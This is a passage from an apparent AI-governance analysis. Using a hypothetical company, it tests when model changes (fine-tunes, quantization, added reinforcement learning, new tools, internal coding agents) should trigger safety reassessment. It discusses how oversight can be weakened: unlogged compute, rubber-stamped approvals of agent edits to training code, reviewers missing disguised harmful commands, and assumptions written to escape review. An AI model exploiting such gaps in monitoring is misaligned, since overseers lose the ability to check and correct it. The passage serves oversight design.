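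Dean and Larsen think further audits could reduce the error to 6%. An error of that size would rarely matter for one model's compute, but it could matter a lot in a company's total. Suppose Larkfield has 200,000 H100 chips and leaves 6% of their work out of the log. The missing work is equivalent to that of 12,000 chips, which, at the speed estimated earlier, could complete all the reinforcement learning behind Lark 4.1 in about 23 days.

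In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a rule delaying a model's internal use depends on records like these, because without them a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking computing jobs under an international treaty aren't ready. An auditor invited by a cooperative company has an easier task, because they can interview staff and inspect the code.

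### Five changes in one year

Suppose Larkfield fully assesses a new model, Lark 5, in January and starts selling it in February. Lark 5 is a little below OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity. Larkfield then makes five changes:

1. In March, a chemicals company uses Larkfield's servers to fine-tune Lark 5 on 200 million tokens of laboratory reports.
2. In May, Larkfield starts selling a quantized copy. It does no better on dangerous tasks, but refuses 95% of 2,000 dangerous requests, compared with 97% for the original.
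3. In July, Larkfield refreshes Lark 5 with six weeks of reinforcement learning on programming, using 5% of the model's original training compute. Its score on a 2,000-question cybersecurity test rises from 60% to 66%.
4. In September, Larkfield lets the refreshed model browse the web and run code on customers' computers.
5. In October, 300 copies of an unreleased model begin editing Larkfield's training code for ten hours every night. Engineers approve the changes each morning.

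The clause below is an illustration, not a quotation from any framework, and its numbers are invented.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. A new version is any change to a model's weights, tools, filters, permissions or groups of users. Larkfield compares it with the last version it fully assessed and records the hashes of both.
> 2. Before using a new version outside an isolated research environment, Larkfield runs the same automated tests on both versions.
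> 3. A fresh assessment is due before that use if:
>    - training since the last full assessment exceeds 2% of the earlier version's training compute, or includes a more capable model's outputs;
>    - the score for any risk rises by more than 3 percentage points;
>    - the refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by more than 1.5 percentage points;
>    - the version gains a tool, permission or group of users that the last assessment assumed it lacked; or
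>    - its agents will together run for more than 10,000 hours in any week, or will change training code or safety tests without a person reading each change.
> 4. Larkfield may limit the assessment to the risks and safeguards that the change could affect.
> 5. A yearly assessment of the fine-tuning service covers customers' fine-tunes of up to 1 billion tokens. It must assume that customers have removed the model's refusals.
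> 6. The head of safety signs a dated note on every new version and gives its hash to an outside reviewer that day. Without a note, an assessment is due.
> 7. Larkfield may release an urgent security fix first and finish the assessment within 20 business days.

Under Anthropic's wording, the next scheduled Risk Report would cover Larkfield's public models anyway, so the table shows whether each change requires anything more.

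| Change | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Illustrative clause | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer fine-tune | Ordinarily nothing | Nothing more | Covered by the yearly assessment | Size of the fine-tune and tests of the service |
| Quantized copy | Ordinarily nothing | Nothing more | Assessment of refusals | Refusal tests on both versions |
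| Reinforcement learning | Disputed | Separate analysis only if Larkfield finds the model significantly more capable | Full assessment | Training log, test scores and signed decision |
| New tools | Probably an assessment | Probably nothing more | Assessment of the risks the tools affect | Tools used in the January tests |
| Internal agents | Disputed | Inclusion in the next report if "large-scale" and "fully autonomous" | Assessment of misalignment and automated research | Job log and approval log |

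#### Fine-tune and quantized copy

If Lark 5 trained on 40 trillion tokens, the customer's fine-tuning added only 0.0005% as much data. A reviewer applying OpenAI's wording could still argue that laboratory reports about toxic chemicals give Larkfield reason to believe the model has become significantly more capable. Tests from January would help settle this if they showed how similar data affected a version of the model without refusals.

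The clause doesn't require Larkfield to screen each customer's model, because false alarms would overwhelm its testers. On a test with 2,000 questions, chance alone would produce a gain of more than 3 points about 2.5% of the time. If Larkfield ran three such tests on each of 3,000 fine-tunes a year, it would get around 220 false alarms.

The quantized copy failed to refuse 100 of the 2,000 dangerous requests, up from 60. This two-point drop in the refusal rate is harder to dismiss as noise, since chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about 1.2 points. The drop would not meet either company's trigger for a new model, because both depend on greater capability. Anthropic's separate promise to report noteworthy departures from its safeguards might apply, but reviewers could disagree about whether two points is noteworthy.

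#### Reinforcement learning and new tools

Reviewers using OpenAI's wording could easily disagree about the July refresh. Lark 5 was already close to the High threshold, so one reviewer might see a plausible chance that the new version had reached it. Another might argue that Larkfield had predicted a gain of 5 to 8 points, so the increase wasn't "unexpectedly significant". They couldn't determine which passage to apply from the test scores, which would show a gain of 6 points, give or take 3.

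Anthropic's wording makes the trigger depend on Larkfield's own conclusion, so the signed decision matters more than the scores. The training log would be enough under the illustrative clause, because 5% is more than 2%.

For the September change, a reviewer would need to know how Larkfield tested Lark 5 in January. If its testers gave the model a browser and a way to run code, the old results might still apply under OpenAI's wording. If they tested it only in a chat window, the new tools would probably require another assessment. Anthropic's wording is about comparing models, so Larkfield could argue that giving an existing model new tools doesn't create a new model to compare.

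#### Internal agents

Larkfield could tell a reviewer that its October agents aren't fully autonomous because engineers approve their work. The reviewer could check this claim against the approval log if the log recorded times. For example, an engineer who approved 12,000 changes in 20 minutes could not have read them all.

Anthropic's February report suggests this concern is realistic. Most Anthropic employees who used Claude Code let it make code changes without asking first. When the software did ask people to approve commands, they seemed bad at catching harmful ones, even with simple disguises, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless. An approval log can therefore prove that a review was too fast to be real, but not that a slower review was careful.

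The illustrative clause doesn't depend on this, because the agents' 21,000 hours a week are well over its limit. Reviewers could see that from the job log even if they couldn't agree on what "autonomous" means. Under OpenAI's wording, they would still be arguing over whether the agents were "significant" and whether they substantially advanced the frontier.

### What the tighter clause costs

Suppose Larkfield's experts need four weeks for a full assessment, three weeks for the internal agents, two weeks for the new tools, and three working days for the refusals. The clause would then require about nine and a half weeks of work, on top of the yearly assessment of the fine-tuning service.

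A strict reading of OpenAI's wording would already require nine of those weeks, for the refresh, the tools and the agents. A lenient reading would require only the two weeks for the tools. Most of the extra work under the clause therefore comes from removing Larkfield's freedom to choose the lenient reading. Compared with Anthropic's wording, almost all the work could be extra, although Larkfield could reuse the results in its scheduled reports.

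Larkfield's own updates would cause fewer false alarms than customers' fine-tunes. If it made ten small updates a year that improved nothing, running three tests on each would produce about 0.7 false alarms a year. Larkfield could also save time by planning ahead. If it had known in July that it would add the tools in September, one assessment could have covered both changes.

The delay may be a greater burden for Larkfield than the experts' time. The July refresh would reach customers four weeks later, and if effective compute across the industry grows ninefold a year, competitors' effective compute would grow about 18% in that time. Larkfield would be under pressure to avoid the clause, and the easiest way might be to write broader assumptions. If its January assessment had assumed that customers could give Lark 5 any tool, no later tool would count as new. The outside reviewer should therefore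 accept an assumption only if Larkfield's testers have tried what it allows.
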